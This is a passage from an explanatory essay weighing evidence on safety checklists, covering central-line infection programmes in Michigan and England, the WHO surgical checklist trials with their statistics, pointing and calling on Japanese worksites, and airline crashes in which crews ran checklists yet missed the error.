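- The leaders mostly persuaded people, but were willing to be tough when persuasion failed.

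This explanation is plausible, but the researchers built it afterwards from the project's plans, its leaders' recollections and general social theory. Nobody had systematically observed the units while the project ran. People who spend years organising meetings and coaching may also be inclined to credit that work. The original study had no comparison group and relied on hospitals' own infection reports, so Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues could not rule out some manipulation of the figures. A later comparison reassured them, because deaths in the participating units fell relative to those in non-participating ones.

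Separating the list's effect from that of the rest of the programme would take an experiment in which some units received only the list and others received everything except the list. A later randomised trial found that hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend, but it tested the whole package. The sceptics are therefore right that the Michigan results don't show what a list can do alone, though they don't show that the list was unimportant either.

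### England tries to match it

Between 2009 and 2011, more than 200 intensive care units in England tried to repeat the result in a programme called *Matching Michigan*. Judged by its final figure, the programme succeeded, with the rate in adult units falling from 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter days to 1.48, close to Michigan's 1.4.

But the units had joined in four groups, and each group started at about the infection rate the previous one had reached. Units still waiting to join were improving as fast as units already in the programme. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, were falling at the same pace. A hospital that looked only at its own figures before and after joining would have credited the programme with an improvement that was probably going to happen anyway.

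Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) spent about 910 hours observing 19 units for *Explaining Matching Michigan*. Staff in one of the 17 units that took part in the programme said it had transformed their care. Staff in five credited it with strengthening work they had already begun, and staff in the other eleven attributed little of what they did to it.

Many of the eleven thought they had already solved the problem, because the government had been promoting nearly the same practices since 2007. One consultant said wearing a hat was basically the only difference. In another unit, someone crossed out the title on the programme's file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan".

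The English organisers had copied most of the Michigan programme's components but little of its contact between units. Each group had two training events, conference calls stopped after poor attendance, and people from different units did not meet again. One unit's safety team held its meetings only by email. A hospital association and a prestigious university had led the work in Michigan, but a government agency led it in England, where some staff suspected that managers would use the infection figures against them.

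Only eight of the 17 units understood that staff should go through the checklist while inserting the line. Others treated it as a form for auditing the insertion afterwards, when it could no longer stop a mistake. Just two units used it consistently during insertion.

Yet handwashing and skin cleaning were good almost everywhere, including in the two units outside the programme. This supports the sceptics, since staff had evidently learned good practice from other sources. It also makes England a poor test of the list, because units that already followed the steps had little left to gain and the waiting units had heard much the same advice. The researchers saw each unit at only one point in time and did not formally audit its practices. One of them, Julian Bion, was also the programme's senior clinical lead.

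In the clearest case of a checklist being useless, a junior doctor described inserting lines with "just a pair of gloves" because the consultant on duty did it that way. Juniors who insisted on the full procedure could expect a miserable day.

### Hospital lists and cockpit lists

Catchpole and Russ (2015), in *The problem with checklists*, make a similar argument about the aviation story that inspired hospital checklists. The prototype of the B-17 bomber crashed in 1935 with its controls locked. Once the plane was in service, pilots easily confused its flap and landing-gear levers, and reducing those accidents took redesigned levers as well as checklists. A hospital that adopts the checklist but keeps its own confusing equipment has copied only part of the remedy.

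Hospital lists often differ from cockpit lists in ways that make them harder to run. Catchpole and Russ compared three:

| List | Items | Words per item | Can someone check each item on the spot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A319, 13 lists for normal and emergency use | 2 to 17 per list, 7 on average | 3 at most | Yes, usually with a one-word reply |
| US health agency's list for central lines | 18 | 4 to 22 | No, some take hours and one is "empower staff" |
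| World Health Organization's surgical list, first edition | 21 | 2 to 16 | Only some, since others need a discussion |

"Empower staff" may be excellent advice, but nobody can check whether it has been done, so a tick beside it means nothing. A cockpit checklist has no boxes and needs no signature. It exists for the pilots, whereas a hospital form is often also read by someone in an office.

*Reality Check for Checklists*, a university article by Nichols about Bosk's work, reports that the *Lancet* paper likened hospitals more to baggage handling than to take-off. Bags come in all shapes, pass through complicated transfers and often arrive in poor condition. Baggage handlers also have checklists, but some suitcases still go to the wrong airport.

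Catchpole and Russ also point out that hospitals rarely know whether the benefit of a surgical checklist comes from the items themselves or from the conversation they start. If the items matter, hospitals should insist that teams complete every one. But if the benefit comes from the conversation, a team that discusses the patient well and skips four boxes is doing better than a team that reads out all 21 in a monotone, even though an audit of completed boxes would score the first team lower. Until someone separates the two effects, a hospital that enforces full completion may be enforcing the wrong thing.

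### Ticked forms and observed work

The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel distinguishes work as imagined, by the people who write procedures, from work as done. Records of completed checks mostly describe work as imagined. Catchpole and Russ say that observers who watch staff use a checklist typically find lower compliance than the hospital's own audits suggest, and that signatures encourage staff to game the system. The gap between procedure and practice can be large. In Westbrook's study, nurses nearly always double-checked but hardly ever did so independently.

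Hamaguchi's study of pointing and calling on building sites in Osaka and Fukushima found a gap between required and actual checks, even though no forms were involved. In Osaka, he watched from 9:30 a.m. to 3 p.m., with a break for lunch, and saw nobody use the method in the 70 tasks that required it.

Every worker Hamaguchi surveyed at the two locations knew the method, and about 70% had been trained in it, so ignorance can't explain the zero count in Osaka. They rated how well they practised it at a modest 2.6 out of 5. The Osaka count comes from one day on one site and the ratings cover both locations, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a manager who saw only the training records and the questionnaire would have thought workers were using the method at least some of the time.

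Hamaguchi also asked workers why they didn't point and call. The more common answers were that nobody around them did it, that they were in a hurry, and that the job was short. Fewer said that it looked silly, was a nuisance or embarrassed them. If workers are right that nobody around them does it, the number stays at zero, because each new worker arrives on a site where nobody points.

### How a check empties out

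Most checks find nothing, which may be the most basic reason they decay. Suppose a hospital performs 10,000 operations a year, and in 20 of them the consent form names the wrong procedure. A nurse who attends 500 operations a year will see about one such form. If she stops reading the forms and just says "yes", she will still be right about 499 times out of 500. Someone else may catch the one error she misses, so she may never learn that her check no longer works.

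The records don't show whether a team reads the forms, either. Teams that never read them tick the box and score 100%, just like teams that read every form and get the wrong ones corrected. Counting how often the check stopped something would be more informative. In this hospital, careful teams should report a total of about 20 wrong forms a year, and a report of none would be alarming. But a target for catches would soon make that count unreliable too, since staff could report trivial ones.

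Completion targets can do direct damage. From 2009 some English hospitals were in schemes that tied a percentage of their income to showing that they followed good practice. A senior nurse told Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues that executives emailed to ask why her unit hadn't submitted its data, so staff went "back to just tick boxing" and lost interest in how doctors inserted the lines. Infection figures are harder to fake than ticks, but they can also mislead. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* notes that units in the programme varied substantially in how they detected, diagnosed and reported infections, so a low rate could partly reflect how hard a unit had looked.

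Lists also grow, because after an accident it is easier to add an item than to remove one, and each new item takes attention from the others. A Japanese company that stores liquid chemicals traced some of its accidents to this. Matsui (2025), in *指差呼称の定着によるオペレーションミス防止と運用改善*, found that workers had too many things to confirm and no clear order of importance, so they believed they had made checks that they had missed. These workers sign the form honestly, so the error is hard to find by questioning them.

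Items that don't fit the case have a similar effect. A surgical team that is asked about heavy blood loss before every minor eye operation learns to answer before the question is finished, and may do the same with the next item, which does matter. Boing Boing's *Hospital checklists work really well — except when they're not used* (2019) reports a survey of British surgical staff who gave three main reasons for skipping items. Some items were inappropriate or illogical for the operation, the check seemed a waste of scarce time, and colleagues mocked people who did it properly and told them to get on with it.

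Some people may also be missing when the check happens. A cockpit crew is two people in adjacent seats with the same interest in a safe take-off. Catchpole and Russ note that an operating room often has no single calm moment when everyone can take part, and that some people put in effort without benefiting directly. If the surgeon is still scrubbing when the nurse reads the list, someone else may answer, and the form will look complete even though the person most likely to know that the plan has changed has said nothing.

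A check that has become a formality can be worse than none because people rely on it. A surgeon may look less carefully at the consent form because a nurse has ticked it. Managers may stop looking for a better safeguard, such as a booking system that won't accept mismatched forms. Bosk and his co-authors considered this complacency a greater threat to safety than almost anything else. Even air crews who spoke a check aloud in full have missed the error it was meant to catch.

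### Can a hollow check recover?

Defenders of checklists reply that these are faults in how organisations introduce them. Pronovost, although a co-author of the *Lancet* article, told Penn Today that checklists can make care safer by improving recall and making minimum expectations clear, provided that people use them wisely (*Hospital Checklists Need a Reality Check, According to Penn Collaborative Study*). *Back to basics* (Clay-Williams and Colligan, 2015) is more cautious. It cites the view that checklists could do for medicine what they did for aviation, but adds that large-scale introductions have had conflicting results, which suggests that checklists are not as simple or effective as people had hoped.

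Hambly offers a stronger reply to the sceptics in *Why Do Doctors Hate Checklists?*, arguing that the surgical checklist itself changed the culture of operating rooms. He says staff resisted at first, but after a year or two senior surgeons were making a show of comparing the patient's wristband with the consent form, and teams shared more information and spoke up more. This is one person's impression, and the surgeons may have been performing for the room. But it is a reasonable objection to the idea that a hospital needs a good culture before a list can help, because a rule that everyone must stop and speak gives a timid nurse an excuse to do so.

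Defenders can blame any checklist failure on a bad introduction and still credit the list when it works. They would have to define a good introduction beforehand, then show that hospitals providing one get better results. Catchpole and Russ say that researchers have published the conditions that favour success, including education, local changes to the list, feedback and support from senior staff, but that these still don't reliably produce benefits.

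In the one English unit that the programme transformed, staff learned from collecting data that their infection rate was high. A young consultant then insisted that a nurse watch every insertion, including his own and those of other consultants. At first he chose senior nurses, who would feel confident enough to interrupt, and encouraged them to do so in front of the junior doctors. The unit's infections fell to zero. This supports both sides, since staff used the checklist as intended, but it took a determined leader to get them to do so.

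Hamaguchi tried to revive pointing and calling at the Osaka site, where workers were repairing a bridge deck. All the workers received training, and their managers learned to praise workers who used the method and correct those who didn't. He visited about every two weeks to observe and coach. About six weeks after the training, workers pointed and called in roughly 90% of cases. Two weeks after the experiment ended, he watched from a nearby pavement, and the figure was about 60%.

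The fall from 90% to 60% suggests that some workers had been doing it for the visitor, and we can't tell from a check two weeks later whether the rest kept it up for a year. Sixty per cent is a large improvement on none, but in questionnaires the workers reported no significant change in their own practice, either in Osaka or in the groups in Fukushima that he didn't visit. In a second experiment, he emailed foremen to praise them for praising their crews, which also produced no significant change. Training and encouragement at a distance had little measurable effect, and the improvement appeared where someone came to observe the workers.

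Matsui's company instead reduced the number of checks. Workers at each site discussed which steps were critical for safety or quality, and the company required pointing and calling at those. It also made workers match a card against a label at the spot, which is harder to do from memory than saying "yoshi". The company taught new and struggling workers individually about the equipment for one to three months, because some accidents had come from not understanding it.

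The company had four accidents from operating errors in 2024. In 2025 it had one, in February, and none after the new rules began in April. This is encouraging, but at four accidents a year, six months without one would happen by chance about one time in seven. The teaching may also explain some of the improvement. Some workers now point and call even where the rules don't require it, while others do so only where they must. Matsui expects the practice to become hollow again unless the company takes further steps.

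## Do checklists reduce deaths and complications? The surgical trials

Completed forms can't show whether a check still works, but death counts might, because hospitals rarely lose track of which patients died. Studies that counted deaths before and after hospitals adopted the Surgical Safety Checklist, which the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced in 2008, have had conflicting results. Deaths fell by almost half in the best-known study but barely changed in a later one with nearly 30 times as many operations.

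### Nineteen items and three pauses

The surgical team goes through the 19 items aloud at three pause points:

1. **Sign in**, before the anaesthetic. At least a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm that the patient has verified their identity, the operation and the site, and that the pulse oximeter (a clip that measures oxygen in the blood) is working. They also cover allergies, the patient's airway and the risk of heavy bleeding.
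2. **Time out**, before the first cut. Everyone in the room gives their name and role and confirms the patient, the site and the procedure. The surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses each raise their concerns about this case. The team confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour and that the right scans are on display.
3. **Sign out**, before the patient leaves the room. A nurse reads out the name of the operation and confirms that the needles, sponges and instruments are all accounted for and that any specimen carries the patient's name. The team then discusses the patient's recovery.

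The checklist's antibiotics item is a reminder, while the team introductions presumably make it easier for a junior nurse to object later. Catchpole and Russ pointed out that if the checklist works, either the items or the conversation could be the reason.

### Eight hospitals

Haynes, Weiser, Gawande and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle and London to Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. Each hospital recorded patient outcomes in one to four of its operating rooms before and after introducing the checklist, which took a week to a month. Deaths in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% of 3,733 patients to 0.8% of 3,955, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

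Every hospital adopted the list, so the study compares patients treated before the change with patients treated after it. Haynes and colleagues did not withhold the list from some operating rooms for comparison, because staff would have carried the new habits from room to room. They reasonably argue that a general trend is unlikely to produce such a large change within a year. Staff may also have done better because they knew they were part of a study, which the researchers could not rule out.

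The results from individual hospitals are harder to interpret than the average. The researchers recorded six safety steps, including timely antibiotics and a sponge count. At one hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, as one would expect if the checklist worked as a reminder. At another, staff took all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after the hospital adopted the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The team briefings may have helped there, but the researchers could not measure how often those took place, and the drop may have been due to chance.

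### A whole province

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used the change as a natural experiment. At 101 hospitals, they compared a three-month period before each hospital adopted a checklist with a three-month period after, excluding the three months immediately before and after adoption. Deaths within 30 days, or later during the same hospital stay, fell from 0.71% of 109,341 operations to 0.65% of 106,370. Complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant.

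In Ontario, the odds of death were 9% lower after hospitals adopted surgical checklists (95% confidence interval from 20% lower to 3% higher). This is consistent with a modest benefit or none, but not with a halving of deaths.

Many of the operations were minor. A fifth were on the eyes, and 61% of patients went home the same day. But deaths fell by much the same proportion among patients who stayed in hospital as overall, from 1.71% to 1.58%, so the minor operations don't explain the result. The complication figures are weaker evidence because Urbach and colleagues took them from administrative records, which can miss events that a trained observer would note.

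Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, wrote an editorial to accompany the study. According to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, he doubted that the hospitals were using the list as often as they reported, and thought that even full use was unlikely to show an effect within three months. His doubt about compliance is well founded, since audits usually find that ticked forms overstate how often the checks were done. His objection about time is awkward for advocates of checklists, because Haynes and colleagues began collecting data in the first week of use and most of their hospitals finished within three months. If that is too short a time for a benefit to appear in Ontario, it is hard to see why deaths halved so quickly in the Haynes study.

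### A random order in Norway

When Urbach and colleagues published, no randomised trial had shown that the list worked. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) then reported a randomised trial from two Norwegian hospitals in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. It was a stepped-wedge trial, in which every group eventually receives the treatment, in random order. Five surgical specialties started using the list at intervals of three to four weeks. Specialties still waiting served as a comparison for those that had started, which helps to separate the effect of the list from changes over time.

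Complications fell from 19.9% of 2,212 operations to 11.5% of the 2,263 in which teams used all three parts of the checklist. That comparison leaves out 820 operations after the start date in which teams used only part of the checklist or none of it. If staff skip the checklist when a patient is in danger, leaving out those operations makes it look more effective than it is. Counting all 3,083 operations is fairer, and complications still fell to 12.4%.

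The mix of patients also changed, with orthopaedics rising from 33% of operations before the checklist to 55% afterwards. Orthopaedic patients have far fewer complications than heart and chest patients, but the estimated benefit stayed almost the same when Haugen and colleagues adjusted for this. The doctors who recorded the complications did not know what the study was measuring, which is another strength.

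The trial's main weakness is that it covered only five specialties. Patients in one specialty share surgeons, nurses and routines, so their results tend to be correlated, and thousands of operations in five groups provide less information than the same number in 50. Haugen and colleagues did not calculate how strong this effect was, so their confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had planned the trial's size on the assumption that deaths would fall from 8% to 6%. At the rates they found, a trial would need about 5,600 patients in each group to have a good chance of confirming the difference, and they had about 2,000. At the smaller hospital, the rate fell from 1.9% to 0.2%, or from roughly a dozen deaths to one. At the larger hospital, the rate hardly changed.

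### South Carolina and Scotland

Haynes and Gawande later took part in studies of much larger programmes. In South Carolina, every hospital was invited to join a twelve-step programme for introducing the checklist, and 14 completed it. These hospitals handled about 40% of the state's inpatient surgery, according to *WHO Surgical Safety Checklist reduces postsurgical deaths* in Becker's ASC Review. Mathias (2017) reports that their death rate fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013, while the rate at the state's other 44 hospitals rose from 3.5% to 3.71%. The researchers put the relative improvement at 22%.

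This study has the comparison group that the eight-hospital study lacked. Becker's Hospital Review reports that death rates in the two groups had followed similar trends before the programme, so the 14 were not already improving faster. But the hospitals chose whether to take part, and the researchers counted only those that finished. A hospital that can complete twelve steps probably has stable management and cooperative surgeons, and may have been improving in other ways. Roughly a quarter of the 22% also comes from death rates rising at the other hospitals, which the checklist can't have caused.

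Scotland adopted the checklist nationally. In the Scottish Government's *Fall in post-surgical deaths*, Gawande, who co-authored the study behind the claim, credits the country with "some of the largest population-wide reductions in surgical deaths ever documented". The study's manuscript, *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland* by Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, describes the checklist in its subtitle as part of a national patient safety initiative. As in Michigan, it is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from the checklist and how much from the measures introduced with it.

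Some of the fall might also have happened anyway, like the drop in infections in England, because surgical results tend to improve over time. If deaths fell by 4% a year for unrelated reasons, a study that looked back after five years would find an 18% reduction even if the list did nothing. Long studies therefore have to show that deaths fell faster after the list was introduced. Short studies are less affected. Over the nine months between the midpoints of Ontario's two periods, the same trend would account for a fall of only 3%, and it would have made the list look better.

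### BetterBirth

The WHO also has a checklist for childbirth, with 28 practices at four pause points: on admission, just before pushing or a caesarean, within an hour of the birth, and on discharge. The BetterBirth trial tested it in 120 public health centres in Uttar Pradesh, India. The trial's protocol, *Effectiveness of the WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program*, describes how the researchers paired similar centres and randomly chose one of each pair to receive the programme. Those centres got a two-day launch, followed by eight months of gradually less frequent visits from a coach, who was a nurse trained in childbirth care.

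This was far more support than Ontario's hospitals had to give their staff. Birth attendants in the coached centres carried out more of the practices, but Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India*, found no significant reduction in the trial's main outcome, which combined deaths of babies and mothers with severe maternal complications in the first week. Gawande was an author of this paper too, so the list's own advocates reported this result.

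One explanation is that coaching improved care at too few births to have a detectable effect on deaths. Suppose that doing every practice properly would prevent a fifth of deaths, and that coaching raises the share of births with proper care from 40% to 60%. Deaths would then fall from 92% to 88% of what they would be without proper care, a reduction of about 4%, which even a large trial could miss. Another possibility is that attendants did the practices without the skill or equipment to do them well. An attendant reminded by a checklist to help a newborn breathe may still not know how, as with the adrenaline pens in the primary care trial.

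BetterBirth shows that better practice doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. This weakens any argument that infers lives saved from completed steps alone, including the argument from simulated emergencies. BetterBirth doesn't show that the surgical checklist fails, because the two checklists address different dangers.

### How many operations it takes to see a change

The surgical results look like this side by side:

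| Study | Comparison | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 8 hospitals, before and after | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101 hospitals, before and after | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant | 3.86% to 3.82%, not significant |
| Haugen and colleagues | 5 specialties in random order | 1.6% to 1.0%, not significant | 19.9% to 12.4%, all operations |
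| South Carolina | 14 hospitals that finished a programme | 3.38% to 2.84% | – |
| | 44 other hospitals | 3.5% to 3.71% | – |

Some of the disagreement is statistical. Few patients die after an operation, so most studies record too few deaths to tell a small benefit from luck. A standard formula gives the number of operations a study needs in each period:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

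Here p₁ is the death rate before the list and p₂ the rate after it. The 7.85 reflects two conventions: the study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real change, and only a 5% chance of announcing one when nothing has changed. Starting from Ontario's rate of 0.71%, the formula gives these numbers:

| True reduction in deaths | New death rate | Operations needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
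| 50% | 0.36% | 6,600 |
| 25% | 0.53% | 31,000 |
| 15% | 0.60% | 90,000 |
| 10% | 0.64% | 209,000 |

The Ontario study covered about 108,000 operations in each period, enough to detect a reduction of about 14%. Urbach and colleagues were therefore right that a lack of data can't explain why they didn't find the large benefits reported in earlier studies. But they would probably have missed a reduction of 10%. These numbers are optimistic, because the formula treats the outcomes of patients at the same hospital as independent.

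A single hospital has almost no chance of measuring the checklist's effect on deaths. The typical Ontario hospital did about 650 operations in three months, so it would expect four or five deaths. If the checklist cut that to two or three, nobody could distinguish the improvement from chance. Urbach and colleagues found no hospital with a significant change in deaths, which is roughly what we would expect whether or not the checklist worked.

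Small studies can also overstate a benefit. With about 3,800 patients in each period and a starting death rate of 1.5%, the eight-hospital study could find a statistically significant fall only if the rate dropped to about 1.0%, a reduction of a third. If the true reduction were 15%, most studies of this size would find nothing significant, and any that did would overstate the benefit at least twofold. Urbach and colleagues suspect that hospitals with good results are also more likely to get them published, which would make the checklist look better than it is.

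The more outcomes a study compares, the more likely it is that one will appear to change by chance. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study of 6,935 patients by Tillman and colleagues. The death rate did not improve (0.9% before the checklist and 1.0% after). The researchers also compared wound infections in seven kinds of surgery. Infections fell significantly after bowel surgery, from 24.1% to 11.5%, and rose after heart surgery, from 7.4% to 13.9%, though that rise was not significant. With seven comparisons, there is about a 30% chance that at least one will look significant when nothing has changed.

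Urbach and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of three before-and-after studies, in which the risk of death with the checklist was 0.57 times the risk without it. Pooling reduces the effect of chance, but any bias the three studies share would remain. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a more recent review, covers 13 studies published between 2009 and 2021, none of which assigned the checklist at random.

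### How fully teams used the list

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where staff completed the whole list in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. In Norway, the figure was 73%.

If Ontario's teams were more like the Dutch ones, the checklist could be quite effective and still reduce deaths only slightly overall. If full use prevented 20% of deaths and teams achieved it in 40% of operations, deaths would fall by 8%, almost exactly the drop found in Ontario. But a checklist that prevented only 8% of deaths and was fully used in every operation would produce the same drop, so we can't tell from the total which explanation is right.

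The obvious next step is to compare patients whose teams completed the list with patients whose teams did not. The Dutch researchers did this. Compared with the period before the list, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients with a complete list, about the same for those with a partial one, and 57% higher for those with none. Those figures look like a strong dose effect, but an ineffective list could produce the same pattern. Imagine 900 routine operations in which 1% of patients die and 100 emergencies in which 10% die:

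| | Routine | Emergency | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List completed | 500 | 10 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1.2% |
| List not completed | 400 | 90 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 2.7% |

In this example, patients with a completed list died less than half as often even though the list had no effect, because staff had no time to complete it when a patient was bleeding. Urbach and colleagues think this kind of selection explains much of the apparent harm from skipping the list in the Dutch figures. The same caution applies to *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital*, which links a heart surgery list to 62% fewer deaths.

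When the South Carolina results came out, Gawande gave the usual defence of checklists that perform poorly, which is that they won't reduce deaths "if surgical teams treat them as just ticking a box" (Medical Xpress, 2017). *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that pooled analyses confirm an overall benefit that varies widely with the quality of implementation, though the papers it cites for this are from 2011 and 2014. This explanation is plausible, and it fits both the Norwegian trial and the South Carolina results. But the Ontario results are hard to square with its simplest version, because 97 of the province's 101 hospitals ran some special programme or training when they introduced the checklist. Urbach and colleagues also found no larger benefit at hospitals that adopted it early, which were presumably more enthusiastic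 about it.

On this evidence, a checklist introduced with care probably reduces complications. The evidence that it reduces deaths is weaker, and advocates should drop the claim that it halves them in ordinary hospitals. Telling hospitals to use a checklist and report their compliance has not produced a detectable benefit, but that doesn't show that the checklist does nothing. Ontario's hospitals did roughly 430,000 operations a year, so if the drop in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% was real and due to the checklist, it would mean about 260 fewer deaths each year.

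### A trial that could settle it

Haugen and colleagues point out that researchers can no longer compare the list with no list in countries such as Britain, where it is national policy. They could still randomly assign some hospitals to receive team training, coaching and regular observation of how staff use the list, while others continue as before. That would test the advocates' main claim, that a list works when teams use it properly. A third group, trained in briefings and speaking up but using the list as before, would help to show whether the list itself matters.

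Researchers should use deaths as the main outcome, because doctors are less likely to forget to record a death than an infection. They should count every patient, including those whose teams skipped the checklist, and use outside observers to measure compliance. They should also follow hospitals for at least a year after the coaches leave, because teams tend to use checklists less carefully over time.

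The trial could be much smaller if it covered only emergency operations. In Ontario, 4.51% of emergency patients died, so detecting a 15% reduction in deaths would take about 14,000 patients in each group instead of 90,000. If differences between hospitals doubled that number, the two groups together would need 56,000 patients, about as many emergencies as Ontario's hospitals handle in 14 months. Recruiting hospitals may be harder, because a hospital that already reports 99% compliance has little reason to think it needs a coach.

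## Why did crews run the checklist and miss the error? The air crashes

The surgical studies could seldom show whether a team that ticked the list had gone through it. Airliners carry voice recorders, so after a crash investigators can compare the crew's answers with how they had set the aircraft. In several crashes, the crew ran the checklist aloud, reached the item that covered their error, and carried on without noticing it.

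### An accurate answer that nobody questioned

On 13 January 1982 Air Florida Flight 90, a Boeing 737, was waiting to leave Washington in heavy snow. After the engines started, the first officer read out "anti-ice" and the captain replied "off", according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Air Florida, Inc. Boeing 737-222, N62AF, Collision with 14th Street Bridge* (1982). The system, which keeps ice from blocking the engine inlets, was indeed off. The flight manual required crews to have it on whenever they expected icing conditions at take-off.

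The aircraft took off 21 minutes later. By then ice had blocked the inlet probes for the gauge that pilots use to set engine power. The gauge showed 2.04, the correct take-off figure, while the engines were producing only 1.70. With too little thrust and snow on its wings, the aircraft barely climbed, hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River. Of the 79 people aboard, 74 died, as did four people on the bridge.

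The captain reported the state of the switch correctly but apparently never considered whether it suited the weather. The NTSB noted that he answered without hesitation and that the crew did not discuss the conditions. Neither pilot had flown jets much in winter, so "off" had probably been the right answer on most of their flights. Japan's labour ministry includes a pause in pointing and calling to separate reading a state from judging whether it is right.

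The manual may also have misled them. It treated snow as wet, and therefore an icing hazard, above 30°F, and the temperature that day was 24°F. The investigators thought the slush around the aircraft should have overridden this guidance, but the recording gives no sign that the crew considered it.

Anti-ice was on the after-start checklist but not on the one for taxi and take-off. Turning the system on at that later point would probably have prevented the crash, but the investigators could only speculate about whether a second prompt would have led the crew to do it. They did not count the omission as a cause, because they expected a professional crew to check anti-ice in such weather with or without a list. That is a poor reason to omit an item, since pilots use checklists for things that professionals should remember anyway. But this crew had already answered "off" once and might well have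 done so again.

During the take-off roll, the first officer said several times that the readings did not look right, but only the captain could abandon the take-off. The captain replied, "Yes it is, there's eighty," referring to their speed in knots, and continued. The investigators calculated that the aircraft could have stopped safely even from 120 knots.

### The right number for the wrong flaps

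Flaps and slats are movable panels on the wings that provide extra lift at low speed. On 31 August 1988, as Delta Flight 1141, a Boeing 727, was about to leave Dallas-Fort Worth, the second officer read out "flaps" and the first officer replied, "Fifteen, fifteen, green light" (NTSB, *Delta Air Lines, Inc. Boeing 727-232, N473DA, Dallas-Fort Worth International Airport, Texas*, 1989).

That was the expected answer, since the crew's data called for a flap setting of 15 degrees on that runway, one gauge showed the inboard flaps and another the outboard flaps, and the green light meant that the slats were out. But the investigators concluded that the crew had not set the flaps and slats for take-off. The recorder picked up no sound of the flap lever moving, and the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that the lever was in the retracted position after the crash. The aircraft lifted off, rolled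 violently and hit an antenna beyond the runway. Fourteen of the 108 people aboard died.

The first officer was probably reciting his usual reply, because someone who had read the gauges would be very unlikely to get all three details wrong. So a specific value in a reply doesn't prove that anyone looked. The pilots' union defended the crew at the hearing and disputed Boeing's wind tunnel data.

The crew had been chatting, and the transcript omits more than ten minutes of talk unrelated to the flight, some of it with a flight attendant. The aircraft was fourth in line for takeoff when the crew restarted an engine they had shut down to save fuel. Less than a minute later, the controller moved them to the front. They finished the taxi checklist, including the flaps item, at about this time.

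The crew had one more clue to the error. As the engines reached take-off power, the second officer noticed that a green light on his panel had not come on. The light shows that a system for shutting off the air conditioning after an engine failure is ready, and the system is ready only when the inboard flaps are out. This flight did not need the system, so he said nothing. Only someone who knew the system well would have connected the missing light with the flaps.

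### Helios, Spanair and a checklist nobody ran

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, a NASA study (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), describes a third case. On 14 August 2005 a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus for Prague with its pressurisation system set to manual, apparently by maintenance staff. The pilots missed this while preparing the cockpit and again when they ran the checklists before starting the engines and after take-off. When the cabin altitude warning sounded, they apparently mistook it for a different warning and kept climbing until they passed out. The plane flew on autopilot for about three hours until it ran out of fuel and crashed, killing all 121 people aboard.

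*Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) gives a hypothetical example of how such an error could get past both checklists. Asked about "pressurization", the captain sees one correctly set selector and says "set". After take-off he sees that a gauge has moved off zero, because some pressure builds up even on the manual setting, and says "checked". Because a single item covers several controls, a pilot can honestly check one of them and approve them all.

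That scene is invented, but the researchers saw something similar on a real flight. A first officer forgot to put the pressurisation system into flight mode, and both pilots then missed the error on two checklists that covered the same panel. Most of the airline's 737s did not need that step, so the first officer may have been following the routine for the more common aircraft.

On 20 August 2008 the crew of Spanair Flight 5022, an MD-82, tried to take off from Madrid without setting the flaps, and the take-off warning did not sound. The same two failures had occurred at Dallas.

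Northwest Airlines Flight 255 crashed in August 1987 with its flaps and slats not out and its warning system not working. It differs from the previous examples because investigators blamed the crew's "failure to use the taxi checklist", as Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes quote them in *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*. A crew that never starts the list needs a reminder to start it, which better wording or a more careful look at the gauges cannot provide.

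Nowinski and colleagues read 1,299 voluntary incident reports from airline operations and found 75 memory errors by pilots. In 74 of these, the pilot forgot to do something at the right moment, and the other involved misremembering information. The largest group, 27 cases, happened mainly because the usual cue was missing. For example, thirteen crews landed without clearance, nearly always because they had forgotten to switch to the tower's radio frequency. Controllers usually tell crews to switch immediately, but some had told these crews to switch later in the approach.

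In a familiar routine, each step reminds the pilot of the next. An interruption or a change in the order removes that reminder, which can make an expert more likely to forget a step done thousands of times. The reports can't show how often this happens, because pilots choose whether to submit them.

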